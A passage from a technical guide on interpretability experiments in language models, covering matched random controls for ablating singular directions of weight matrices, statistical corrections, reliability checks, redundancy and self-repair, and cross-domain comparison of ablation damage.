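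Removing the weakest active directions is a different kind of control. They have so little energy that removing them safely shows only that removing a few learned directions isn't harmful in itself, not what a large change would do. Even removing these weak directions isn't always safe, as Xu found with the unembedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the weakest 5% or 10% of the unembedding's directions moved the logits more than removing random ones did.

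### Building a spectrum-matched control

Shihab and colleagues build their main random control from the singular values of the part they remove. For a single direction k, the procedure is:

1. Decompose W and record the strength σₖ.
2. Draw two lists of independent normal random numbers, one as long as the matrix's output and one as long as its input. Divide each list by its length as a vector to get p and q. Every direction is equally likely.
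3. Compute the squared overlaps (p · uₖ)² and (q · vₖ)². If either is above 0.10, draw again, so that the control doesn't partly remove the direction under test.
4. Replace W with W − σₖpqᵀ and check that the change has σₖ as its only nonzero singular value.
5. Score the same probe items as in the real ablation, then repeat with new draws.

For a group of directions, p and q become matrices P and Q with one column per direction. The experimenter uses a QR decomposition to make the columns of each matrix perpendicular, then subtracts PΣQᵀ, where Σ contains the removed singular values. When the map uses a head's slice of a matrix, the random vectors should stay within that slice, because otherwise the control would spread its change over every head.

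This control changes the matrix by exactly the same amount, but it adds a component instead of removing one. Deleting σₖuₖvₖᵀ lowers the matrix's squared Frobenius norm by σₖ². Subtracting σₖpqᵀ raises it by about σₖ², because W has almost no component along a random pair of vectors. This creates a new connection that writes −p whenever the input contains q. The test therefore compares losing a learned connection with gaining an equally strong random one.

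Matching the effect on real text takes one more step. With C the average of xxᵀ over a calibration text, removing direction k changes the output by a root-mean-square amount of σₖ√(vₖᵀCvₖ). A random change of strength c changes it by c√(qᵀCq), so the two are equal when

c = σₖ √(vₖᵀCvₖ / qᵀCq)

Suppose σₖ is 2, and a typical input contains 3 units of vₖ but 1 unit of q. The ablation then changes the output by 6 units, and the spectrum-matched control changes it by 2. Raising c from 2 to 6 makes the two changes equal in size, but the spectra no longer match.

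Running both controls helps show why the model depends on a direction. If ablating the direction does more damage than ablating the spectrum-matched controls but no more than ablating the activation-matched ones, the model depends on it because it carries a lot of signal. If it does more damage than both, the later layers are also unusually sensitive to what the direction writes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a similar control for sparse autoencoder features. The control removes random features until their combined contribution to the residual stream is as large as that of the features under test, which separates the effect of which features are removed from the effect of how much is removed.

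Shihab and colleagues match activations more loosely. They add noise outside the strongest directions, scaled so that the typical activation size and the logit variance are close to their values after the real deletion. The median mismatches were 1.8% and 2.6%. This matches the activations after the edit but not how much the edit changed them, and two edits can leave activations equally large even if one changed them far more.

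### Deleting the strongest query-key directions

The main experiment in the same paper is the most thorough use of such controls on singular directions. Shihab and colleagues tested three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen2.5 14B) and the instruction-tuned Phi-3-Mini. In nine layers of each model, or twelve in Qwen, they deleted the strongest 1% of active directions from every head's query and key matrices (two directions per matrix in a Llama head). They compared the result with the average of five spectrum-matched random controls on five benchmarks. Besides GSM8K and MMLU with written-out reasoning, they used ARC-Challenge (school science questions), DROP (questions about a passage that often require counting or arithmetic) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

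The models kept between 42.1% and 89.2% of their original scores. Deleting the learned directions cost 6.3 to 33.9 percentage points, while the random controls cost 1.0 to 5.3. This table gives the difference, the extra points lost when the deleted directions were the learned ones:

| Benchmark | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.5 | 23.1 | 28.7 | 22.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 16.0 | 24.4 | 17.0 | 3.5 |
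| DROP | 20.6 | 23.7 | 19.5 | 18.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.8 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| MMLU with reasoning | 21.6 | 4.2 | 30.3 | 29.3 |

All 20 differences are positive, and 18 remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The exceptions are Phi on ARC-Challenge and Mistral on MMLU, where the intervals include zero. Phi kept both the largest and the smallest share of its performance, so a model can depend heavily on these directions for one benchmark and hardly at all for another.

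The other controls, averaged over the five benchmarks for Llama, help to rule out simpler explanations:

| Change to the query and key matrices | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Strongest directions deleted | 22.8 |
| Strongest directions replaced by random ones of equal strength | 7.0 |
| Activation-matched noise | 3.5 |
| Spectrum-matched random change | 3.1 |
| Weakest active directions deleted | 0.6 |

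The second row is hard to reconcile with the first. Shihab and colleagues cite it as evidence that the orientation of the learned directions matters, because this edit does more damage than the other random changes. But the edit also removes the learned directions completely, and putting random directions in their place restores more than two-thirds of the lost performance. That shouldn't happen if the model needs the learned directions. Part of the damage may come from the attention scores losing overall strength, which random directions could partly restore. But multiplying what remained by 1.24 to restore the matrices' original energy did not help on GSM8K, where the score was 31.9 with rescaling and 32.7 without. The paper doesn't explain the result.

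Llama's GSM8K score fell further the more the directions were weakened. It lost 3.9 points with them at three-quarters of their original strength, 11.0 at half, 19.2 at a quarter and 25.1 when they were deleted. Llama and Qwen models further trained to follow instructions or do mathematics also lost more than 20 points on GSM8K, but little more than one under the random controls.

Shihab and colleagues then edited other parts of Llama and measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles:

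| Strongest 1% deleted from | Average points lost on the benchmarks | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | 19.5 | 0.10 |
| Value and output matrices | 11.6 | 0.08 |
| MLP matrices | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| All of these | 27.4 | 0.22 |
| Random control | 2.0 | 0.05 |

The query-key edit did about ten times as much harm as the random control on the benchmarks, but only twice as much on Wikipedia text. If the intact perplexity was near the 6.24 reported for this model on WikiText-2, a rise of 0.10 is only about 0.016 nats per token. A fragility map that measured damage only on general prose could easily have missed these directions. The damage also extended beyond reasoning benchmarks. Accuracy at tracking which person or thing a long text refers to fell by 11.8 points, compared with 3.5 on IFEval and 1.9 on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense pronoun resolution. The paper gives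 no random-control scores for these three tests, so the smaller drops may reflect only the size of the edit.

The component results don't show that attention matters more than the MLP, because the deletions removed a different amount of energy from each component, and a single random control can't match them all. The reported losses for the query-key edit are also inconsistent, since the component table has Llama losing 15.2 points on BIG-Bench Hard and 13.8 on MMLU, while the main results imply 20.1 and 26.9.

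The experiment is strong evidence that a model can depend on particular directions far more than the size of the change would suggest. But it removes groups of directions across many heads and layers at once, and it measures benchmark scores rather than the log-likelihood damage from removing any single direction.

### How many random draws

Random controls differ from one another, and a single draw might happen to be unusually harmless or unusually harmful. A simple test ranks the real ablation among its controls. With B controls, of which b do at least as much damage as the real ablation,

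p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the smallest possible p-value with B controls is 1/(B + 1). With one control it is 0.5, so even a large difference could easily be due to chance by this test. Five controls give 0.17, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05.

Many studies use fewer random draws. *DV-Lens* (2026) compares edits to selected weight columns, which succeed 30.8% of the time, with edits to random columns of similar size, which succeed 3.1% of the time. It uses one random draw per comparison and acknowledges that the result doesn't measure how much the controls vary. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) averages over ten random sets. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) uses eight draws for each of 72 altered prompts on which a model fails. Moving the model's activations halfway back toward those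 for the original prompt rescued 51.4% of the failures, while random moves of the same size rescued 2.8%.

Shihab and colleagues could get significant results with only five controls because they resampled the benchmark questions and treated the five random orientations as fixed. Their intervals show that the difference would probably hold for other questions, but they don't measure how a sixth random orientation would behave. In most cells, though, the gap is so large that an unlucky choice of five orientations is unlikely to explain it.

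In a large sweep, the experimenter can reuse controls, because a spectrum-matched control depends only on the matrix and the strength σₖ. A long run of directions with nearly equal singular values can share one set of several hundred draws. For the few strongest directions, they can run controls at several strengths and interpolate.

It also helps to check that the controls affect the model's output. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), projecting a fitted direction out of the residual stream reduced the number of responses with a particular behaviour from 21 in 50 to 9. Projecting out a random direction left 19 with the behaviour, but changed the text of 42 of the 50 responses. The random projection may still have disturbed the model less, because activations usually have a much smaller component along a random direction than along a fitted one.

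The test should also compare the effect of ablating the direction directly with the effect of ablating its controls. Even if only the first differs significantly from the intact model, the two effects may be nearly equal and lie just on either side of the threshold. In *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery*, Basavaraj and Kumar (2026) trained small models whose attention heads could learn to subtract the part of their output along their own value vector. Over eight pairs of runs, the loss was 0.0029 nats lower than in ordinary models. When the heads used a fixed arbitrary direction instead, the loss was 0.0011 nats higher than in ordinary models, which was not significant. A direct comparison of the two kinds of edited model found a difference of 0.0040 nats (p = 0.0018). This supports their claim that the direction matters, although they did not match the sizes of the two subtractions.

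### False alarms across the whole map

A map of 1,000 directions in five domains has 5,000 cells. If no direction did more damage than its controls, a test at the 5% level would still flag about 250 cells. If 100 cells contain real effects and the test detects 80, it will also flag about 245 of the other 4,900, so about three-quarters of the flagged cells will be false positives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner. Without correction for the number of tests, the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper reproduces the problem in a BERT model with random weights, where some features of the activations correlate "significantly" with whether a film review is positive. It recommends comparing any finding with the same analysis of a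 randomized network. Damage from ablation is better compared with damage from random changes to the trained model. A fully random network would be too easy a comparison, because it already predicts text so badly that ablation can hardly make it worse.

There are three common corrections for multiple tests:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 5,000 cells the threshold becomes 0.00001, or about 4.3 standard errors in a one-sided test. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%.
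- The Holm correction gives the same guarantee but finds more. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/5,000, the second with 0.05/4,999 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Shihab and colleagues used it for their 20 comparisons.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg correction accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share of the findings to 5%. It looks for the largest i such that the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/5,000, and keeps the first i cells. If exactly 100 cells have p-values of 0.001 or less, it keeps at least those 100.

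Benjamini-Hochberg suits a map meant to produce candidates for further tests. The method's usual guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which is plausible but not certain for cells that share probe items. Holm is better when someone will act on a single cell, for instance by editing the model.

The test should be whether removing a direction does more damage than the matched controls do. Removing a direction nearly always changes the predictions a little, so with enough probe items almost every cell will differ significantly from zero. Zero is therefore the wrong baseline, and no correction can make up for using it.

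Testing every cell against its own controls is impractical, since a rank-based p-value of 0.00001 requires 99,999 draws. An experimenter can more realistically choose 50 candidates on one set of items, decide in advance which domain to test each one in, and run the controls on a separate set. At 30 seconds per run, 99 controls for each candidate take about 41 hours on one processor. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.01, which passes the Benjamini-Hochberg correction only if at least ten of the 50 candidates cause more damage than all their controls. If only three do, the experimenter needs more draws and can get them with the least compute by sharing draws between directions of similar strength.

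### Repeating the map on a second half of the probes

Corrections limit false alarms but do not show whether the map as a whole is stable, which a split-half test can check. The experimenter divides the probe items into two halves, measures every direction's damage on each, and correlates the results within each domain. A correlation near 1 means that the directions rank the same way on both halves, while one near 0 means that the ranking is mostly noise.

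Basavaraj and Kumar ran this test on frozen models, removing the part of each attention head's output along its own value vector, one head at a time. With 64 documents of 128 tokens in each half, the effects measured on the two halves correlated at 0.80 in GPT-2 but only 0.42 in Pythia 160M and 0.53 in Pythia 410M. They call an effect reliable at 0.6 or above and unresolvable below 0.3. The cosine similarity between each head's output and its value vector, which they hoped would predict the effect, had a reliability above 0.99 in all three models, even where the effect itself was noisy.

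The correlation between halves understates the reliability of a map that uses all the items. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates the reliability with n times as many items as one half contains:

rₙ = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 2, the value for Pythia 160M rises from 0.42 to 0.59. Reaching 0.8 would take about 5.5 times as many documents as one half contains, or roughly 350. These figures are approximate because Basavaraj and Kumar correlated ranks, and the formula assumes ordinary correlations. The result also depends on how the documents are split. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), which measures the reliability of human judgments about grammar, averages the correlations from ten random splits before applying the formula.

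A single correlation can be misleading for a fragility map, because ablating most directions may do almost no damage. The order of those directions is then random, so the rank correlation can be low even if the few important directions stand out clearly in both halves. A handful of very damaging directions can also push an ordinary correlation close to 1 while the rest of the map is noise. It helps to report how many of the 50 most damaging directions in one half are also among the top 50 in the other. In a map of 1,000 directions, chance alone would give two or three.

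Two halves of the same probe set also share their style of question. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish the variation caused by drawing new examples of the same kind from the variation caused by rewording the prompts. They find that prompts with different templates tend to activate different parts of a model, so adding more examples from one template would not solve the problem. A mathematics probe containing only problems such as "14 × 3 =" could therefore pass a split-half test and still produce a different map when the same problems are written in words. The experimenter can check this by first confirming that the map is stable across two halves with the same templates, then rewriting the second half with different ones.

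## Checking for redundancy and compensation

Matched controls help to interpret high damage, but low damage needs different checks. The model may not use the direction, but low damage can also come from redundancy (another direction carries the same information), from compensation, or from a probe set with no examples where the model uses the direction.

### Two directions that matter only together

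Suppose that directions A and B, in two different heads, each add 1 unit of the same vector u to the residual stream when the text calls for a certain answer. A later MLP raises that answer's logit by 4 if the residual stream contains at least 1 unit of u, and by proportionally less if it contains under 1 unit. Only one other token has a non-negligible probability, and without the MLP's contribution the two would be equally likely.

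| Removed | Units of u | Probability of the answer | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0.982 | |
| A | 1 | 0.982 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.982 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.500 | 0.675 |

The interaction between two ablations is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

I(A, B) = D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B)

Here it is 0.675 nats, which is all of the joint damage. A gradient screen would also miss both directions. The MLP's output doesn't change when the amount of u moves slightly above or below 2, so the first-order and second-order scores are both zero.

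The interaction can also be negative. If B only processes what A writes, removing either breaks the same computation, so removing both does no more damage than removing one.

A positive interaction doesn't always mean that one direction can replace the other. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and the answer leads by a logit margin of 4 because A and B each independently add 2 to its logit. Removing one direction does 0.109 nats of damage and removing both does 0.675, so the interaction is 0.457 nats. This comes entirely from the softmax, because a nearly certain answer can lose some of its margin without losing much probability. The margin falls by 2 when either direction is removed and by 4 when both are, so the interaction is zero when measured on the margin. Calculating the interaction on both log-likelihood and margin helps distinguish redundancy from this softmax effect.

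### Information that survives an ablation

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found extensive redundancy in trained networks. The experiments use linear classifiers, usually called probes, that read some quantity from a layer's activations. These probes are unrelated to the probe sets of a fragility map. A common way to test whether the model needs the quantity is to project the classifier's direction out of the residual stream and measure how far the model's accuracy falls.

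Jiang's models had to keep track of something along a sequence. In Parity, it was whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even; in S₃, the combined result of rearrangements of three objects; and in Dyck-2, the nesting depth of two kinds of brackets. Most were small, with four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. They included transformers and four designs that carry a running state instead of using attention (LSTM, GRU, Mamba and Mamba-2). Jiang also fine-tuned Pythia 160M, Pythia 410M and Mamba 130M, and repeated each experiment with four training runs.

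Projecting out the direction did not remove the information. In 58 of 60 runs of the small models, a new classifier trained on the altered activations came within 0.02 of the original classifier's accuracy. This would happen if a layer held the same quantity in two coordinates and the original classifier used only the first, because deleting that coordinate would leave a complete copy in the other.

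To remove the information more thoroughly, Jiang trained a new classifier after each deletion and deleted its direction too, stopping when no linear classifier beat chance or 100 directions had been deleted. On Parity and S₃, removing one direction had reduced the small models' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing as many random directions lowered it by at most 3.9%. The null result from removing one direction was therefore almost no evidence about whether the models needed the information.

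Mamba on Parity was the exception, with an average loss of 46% that varied widely between runs. In one run, deleting 23 directions reduced the classifier to chance but did not hurt the model's performance. That network did not need the information at that layer, at least in a form that a linear classifier can read.

The fine-tuned models held the information more redundantly, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 deletions. On Parity, the incomplete removal reduced above-chance accuracy by 71% in Pythia 160M and 89% in Mamba 130M. Deleting random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

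Jiang also compared layers. On Dyck-2, the layer where the classifier was most accurate was not the layer where removing its direction did the most harm:

| Model | Layer with the best classifier | Accuracy lost there | Layer with the largest loss | Accuracy lost there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% |
| Pythia 410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% |
| Mamba 130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% |

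Layers are numbered from 0, and losses are again shares of above-chance accuracy. The largest losses have standard deviations of 19 to 23 percentage points across the four runs, so the exact layers are uncertain for the Pythia models. Mamba's contrast between 46.3% and 0.7% is much clearer. On Parity and S₃, the two layers were the same in Pythia 160M, and in Mamba 130M no layer's loss clearly exceeded the loss from random directions.

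Ablating one singular direction deletes less than Jiang's projections do, so low damage in a single cell of a fragility map is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't depend on the information.

### Removing several directions at once

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyzes how removing several directions together affects a model's decisions. The theory represents the model's preference between two answers as a score, which is the sum of contributions from several directions and a remainder. A positive score gives one answer and a negative score the other. For two inputs that need scores of opposite sign, removing a set of directions makes the scores equal exactly when the contributions from that set account for the entire difference between them. The model then gives both inputs the same answer and gets one wrong. If the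 removed contributions also average zero over the pair, the shared score is the average of the two original scores.

Khemais constructs an example in which removing any single direction leaves the answer unchanged. For an input that needs a negative score, three directions contribute −0.5 each and a constant adds +0.5, for a total of −1. Removing one direction leaves −0.5, which is still correct, but removing all three leaves +0.5, which is wrong. Each direction therefore looks dispensable when ablated alone, but patching just one changes the answer. Each direction contributes +1 on the other input, and substituting that value for a single direction raises the score from −1 to +0.5.

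Log-likelihood is less likely than accuracy to miss a redundant direction here. If the score is the logit difference between two tokens, removing one of the three directions lowers log-likelihood by 0.16 nats, although the answer stays the same. In the earlier MLP example, however, log-likelihood did not change until both directions were removed.

Khemais tested the theory on very small transformers trained on synthetic recall tasks. Five had four layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream, and a sixth had three layers and a 48-dimensional one. Khemais removed directions from the weights, but chose them using differences in activations rather than the weights' singular value decomposition.

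The five larger networks read a list of keys and values, then a marker and a token. One marker meant that the token was the key to look up, and the other meant that it was a coded key the network first had to decode by a fixed rule. In one network, removing a single direction from an attention head made the network decode 93% of the plain keys by mistake, while it still handled 96% of the coded ones correctly. Also removing directions from the same layer's MLP reversed the error, so that the network handled 99.7% of the plain keys correctly but looked up 97.7% of the coded ones without decoding them. In a map with one column for each format, the second removal would repair the damage in one column and create it in the other, so interactions have to be calculated separately for each domain.

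The simplest form of the theory can't explain this reversal, because it assumes that removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged. In a transformer, the MLP's input includes the output of the attention heads in its layer, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's output. Across 39 sets of removals in the five networks, the simple theory predicted the edited network's answer less often when the measured interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). A cutoff that had separated good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 sets misclassified nine of the 39. The theory helps explain why joint removals can have unexpected effects, but the experimenter still has to measure those effects.

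### Compensation by later layers

Redundancy is present in the intact model, whereas compensation occurs only when later layers respond to an ablation. Researchers described compensation in GPT-2 Small in 2022, using a task in which the model names who received an object. When they removed the attention heads that copy the correct name, other heads copied it instead.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. They compared the direct and total effects on the top token's logit. The direct effect was measured with all later layers held at their original outputs, and the total effect was measured with those layers recomputing.

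For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though later layers build on earlier ones. In the middle layers, the later responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally push the top token's logit down and now did so less. The model compensated even though its developers had trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The 2022 researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

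Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models from several families compensate on general text when a single attention head is ablated. They measured compensation as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on it. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the compensation is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Compensation varied greatly from token to token, and was sometimes large enough that ablation improved the prediction.

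Some of the repair comes from normalization. Ablating a head often makes the final residual vector smaller, and dividing by a smaller size enlarges what remains. Suppose the head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit of 10, and normalization enlarges the rest by 2%. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they consider rough. In one head they examined closely, deletion shrank the vector on every token where the head mattered most, while resampling did so on 91% of them. Since a fragility map normally uses deletion, normalization may be lowering many of its values.

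Repair can also occur without replacement, when a later component stops counteracting the ablated one. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that behave this way, with different neurons on different prompts. In such cases the measured damage arguably doesn't understate the component's effect, because its net contribution to the logit in the intact model was only 0.3.

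More recent work tries to identify the parts that compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returned to the name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small. Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only slightly, from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

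Their method ranks every other head by how much the effect of ablating it grows after the main heads are removed. It placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model alone. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer found the backups, so the backups' response was specific to the loss of the main heads. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component until the main heads are removed.

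The method's results are weaker outside this well-documented case. Its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering four mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12. None of these three studies ablated singular directions, so they don't show how strongly a model compensates for losing just one.

### Directions that the probe set misses

Ablating a direction will show little damage if the direction matters on few tokens in the probe set, even if nothing can substitute for it. Rushing and Nanda found that a head's direct effect is large on only a small share of tokens, so they often measured only the top 2%. One singular direction may matter even more rarely. If it affects one token in 500, a probe set with 200 independent single-token targets has about a two-thirds chance of containing none of those tokens.

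To check whether the probe items exercise the direction, the experimenter can record its contribution, σₖ(vₖ · x), on those items and on a large, varied sample of text. If the contribution is far larger on some of the sample than anywhere in the probe set, the low damage is uninformative, and the experimenter can add items similar to the texts that produced the large values. If the contribution is large on the probe items, redundancy and compensation are more likely explanations.

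### Checks to run

The simplest check for redundancy is to ablate the leading candidates in pairs. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, which take about ten hours at 30 seconds each. The candidates should include directions that contribute a lot but cause little damage when ablated alone, because a list based only on damage would leave out A and B from the first example. Random pairs matched for strength provide the baseline, since the softmax alone can produce a positive interaction.

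Removing directions in pairs does not always reveal redundancy. If a third direction also wrote 1 unit of u in that example, removing any two would still do no damage. A broader search, following Gong and colleagues, removes a whole set of candidates and looks for directions whose importance then grows. A gradient version of their method found the backup heads almost as well as exact ablation did. For a fragility map, the gradient version would mean calculating the first-order scores once in the intact model and once in the ablated one, which covers every direction with little compute.

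A cumulative removal curve shows how far the redundancy extends. The experimenter removes 1, 2, 4, 8 and more directions and plots the damage alongside the damage from random removals of the same size. A curve that stays flat and then rises steeply suggests redundancy. Re-ranking the directions after each step works better than keeping the original order, because directions that seemed harmless at first may have become important.

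Jiang's results show how to read such a curve. In the LSTMs trained on Parity, removing 32 directions reduced above-chance accuracy by 45% and removing 100 reduced it by 97%, while removing random directions did not reduce it. In the transformers trained on Dyck-2, removing 32 directions reduced it by 83%, compared with 4% for random ones. But removing 100 of the layer's 128 directions at random reduced it by 59%, so the far end of that curve is much weaker evidence that the model depends on the chosen directions in particular.

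To check for compensation, the experimenter can freeze the later layers by storing their attention and MLP outputs and the normalization factors from an intact run, then reusing these values after the ablation. The loss that remains is the direct damage, while an ordinary cell of the map contains the total damage. For a direction in an output or down matrix, this only requires subtracting the direction's contribution from the final residual vector before the unembedding.

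| Direct damage | Total damage | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Later layers compensate, or had been cancelling the contribution |
| Low | High | Later layers need what the direction writes |
| High | High | The direction affects the prediction and later layers repair little |
| Low | Low | Redundancy, a probe set that misses the direction, or a direction that is really unused |

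Total damage better predicts an edit's immediate effect, because later layers can still respond to the edit. Direct damage helps explain why that effect is small.

Freezing one later component at a time can then show which ones compensate for the ablation. When Gong and colleagues held the eight backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The direction of the change helps distinguish backups from components that had been cancelling the ablated one. A backup's contribution to the right answer grows after the ablation, while a cancelling component's contribution starts negative and moves toward zero. Freezing only the normalization factors isolates the effect of rescaling.

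Freezing is least useful for early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effects, because later layers process nearly all of their output. Ablating a direction in an early layer therefore normally does little direct damage, and joint ablation is a better way to check whether another direction substitutes for it.

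## Comparing damage across domains

An experimenter might compare the columns of a fragility map to find out whether the model needs a certain direction mainly for mathematics or for everything, or whether mathematics and code overall depend on the same directions. Raw damage is a poor guide to either question, because random changes of equal size also damage some domains more than others.

### Raw damage, normalized damage and specificity

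Matched controls provide a common scale. If C(k, d) is the average damage that direction k's controls do in domain d, and s(k, d) is the standard deviation of that damage, then the normalized damage is

Z(k, d) = [D(k, d) − C(k, d)] / s(k, d)

A value of 2 means that the real ablation did more damage than the average control, by twice the controls' standard deviation. Specificity is the direction's lead in one domain over whichever other domain it damages most:

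S(k, d) = Z(k, d) − max Z(k, d′), over all other domains d′

In this invented map, each measure picks a different "mathematics direction":

| Direction (invented) | Damage in mathematics (nats) | Controls in mathematics (mean ± SD) | Normalized: mathematics | Normalized: code | Normalized: French | Specificity for mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 ± 0.050 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
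| 2 | 0.120 | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.002 ± 0.002 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Removing direction 1 does the most raw damage, but only because the direction is strong. Random changes of the same strength do three-quarters as much. Removing direction 2 does twelve times as much raw damage as its average control and has the highest normalized damage, but the model depends on this direction almost as much for code and French. Direction 3 is the only one with strong evidence of being a mathematics direction, although removing it lowers the typical probability of the right token by just 3%.

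Subtracting the raw damage in one domain from the raw damage in another would have given the wrong answer. Suppose removing direction 1 does 0.290 nats of damage in code, where removing its controls does 0.180 ± 0.050. The raw damage from direction 1 is then 0.110 nats greater in mathematics than in code, a difference more than three times the total damage from direction 3. But removing the controls also does more damage in mathematics than in code, and the difference disappears after normalization.

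Normalized damage can make a trivial loss look very large when the controls barely differ from one another, because s is then tiny. A direction should therefore also meet a minimum raw damage. To test a specificity value, the experimenter can calculate S for each control as if it were a real direction and count how many score at least as high.

The definition uses the worst-hit other domain because an average can hide a second domain that depends on the direction just as much. Deng and colleagues ranked their residual-stream features by how much more active each was in one language than on average across nine others. Suppose a feature's activation averages 10 in French, 9 in Spanish and 0 in the remaining eight languages. The average across the nine languages other than French is 1, so the feature scores 9 and appears specific to French, even though its activation is only 1 higher in French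 than in Spanish.

Similarly, in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the feature that ranked second for French was also among the top two for Spanish. Removing the top two French features in those layers also raised the loss on Spanish, while the loss on Japanese hardly changed in any layer. A map with columns only for French and Japanese would not have shown this overlap. These features are directions in the residual stream, not terms of a weight matrix, but an experimenter can find singular directions that write along a feature by taking its dot product with each output vector u.

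### Directions that every text needs

An experimenter who tests only mathematics can't tell a "mathematics direction" from a direction the model needs for any coherent text, because removing either one ruins the model's performance on mathematics.

For example, Bair, Xu and colleagues set the output of selected attention heads to zero in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters (*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, 2026). The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads. The first row gives the intact model's scores, and the other rows give the change from those scores in percentage points. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a short description.

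| Heads removed | GSM8K | Arithmetic | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5 | 85.3 | 79.3 | 68.0 |
| Layer 1, head 29 | −77.3 | −85.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 |
| Layer 1, head 31 | −77.2 | −85.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 |
| Five mathematics heads | −40.6 | −60.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Five random heads | −6.0 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.2 |

Removing head 29 of layer 1 does nearly twice as much harm on GSM8K as removing all five mathematics heads together. It also reduces MMLU accuracy to about the level of guessing and both coding scores to zero, so the head is not specific to mathematics, as GSM8K alone would suggest. Without it, the model repeated a single sentence on mathematics problems and answered every problem in one of the coding benchmarks with the same function for testing whether a number is prime.

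Bair and colleagues call these universal heads, and found them in the first two layers of five of the six models. The name is slightly too strong, because removing head 31 left MMLU almost unchanged, and removing head 29 barely affected swearing and rhyming, which they tested with their own prompts. One universal head in layer 0 attends overwhelmingly to the first token, so it may help create the attention sink.

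The mathematics heads look much more specific. Two of them, head 21 of layer 16 and head 13 of layer 15, account for most of the drop in the GSM8K score. Earlier work on arithmetic found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Replacing the five heads' outputs with their averages instead of zero still lowered the score by 36.3 points, so the model depends on more than a constant offset from them.

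Test format could still make the damage look specific to one domain when it isn't. GSM8K requires a written solution, while Bair and colleagues' four general-ability benchmarks are all multiple-choice. Scores also fell on the arithmetic benchmark, which compares the likelihoods of given answers, so format can't explain the mathematics result. It might explain more of the coding result, because both coding benchmarks require written programs.

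In two smaller Llama models, removing a single head brought scores on MMLU and on a test of hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge down to about chance, but left scores on HellaSwag and two other multiple-choice benchmarks intact. The head probably handles a question format that the two knowledge tests share. A map that covered each domain in only one format could easily mislabel it as a knowledge head.

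In Llama 3.1 8B, a head's value-output product has up to 128 singular directions, and zeroing the head removes them all, whereas each row of a fragility map covers only one. A head that matters only for mathematics is a good place to look for directions specific to that domain, but the damage could come from one direction or be spread over dozens. A universal head might also contain a few directions that matter for only one domain.

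### Comparing whole columns

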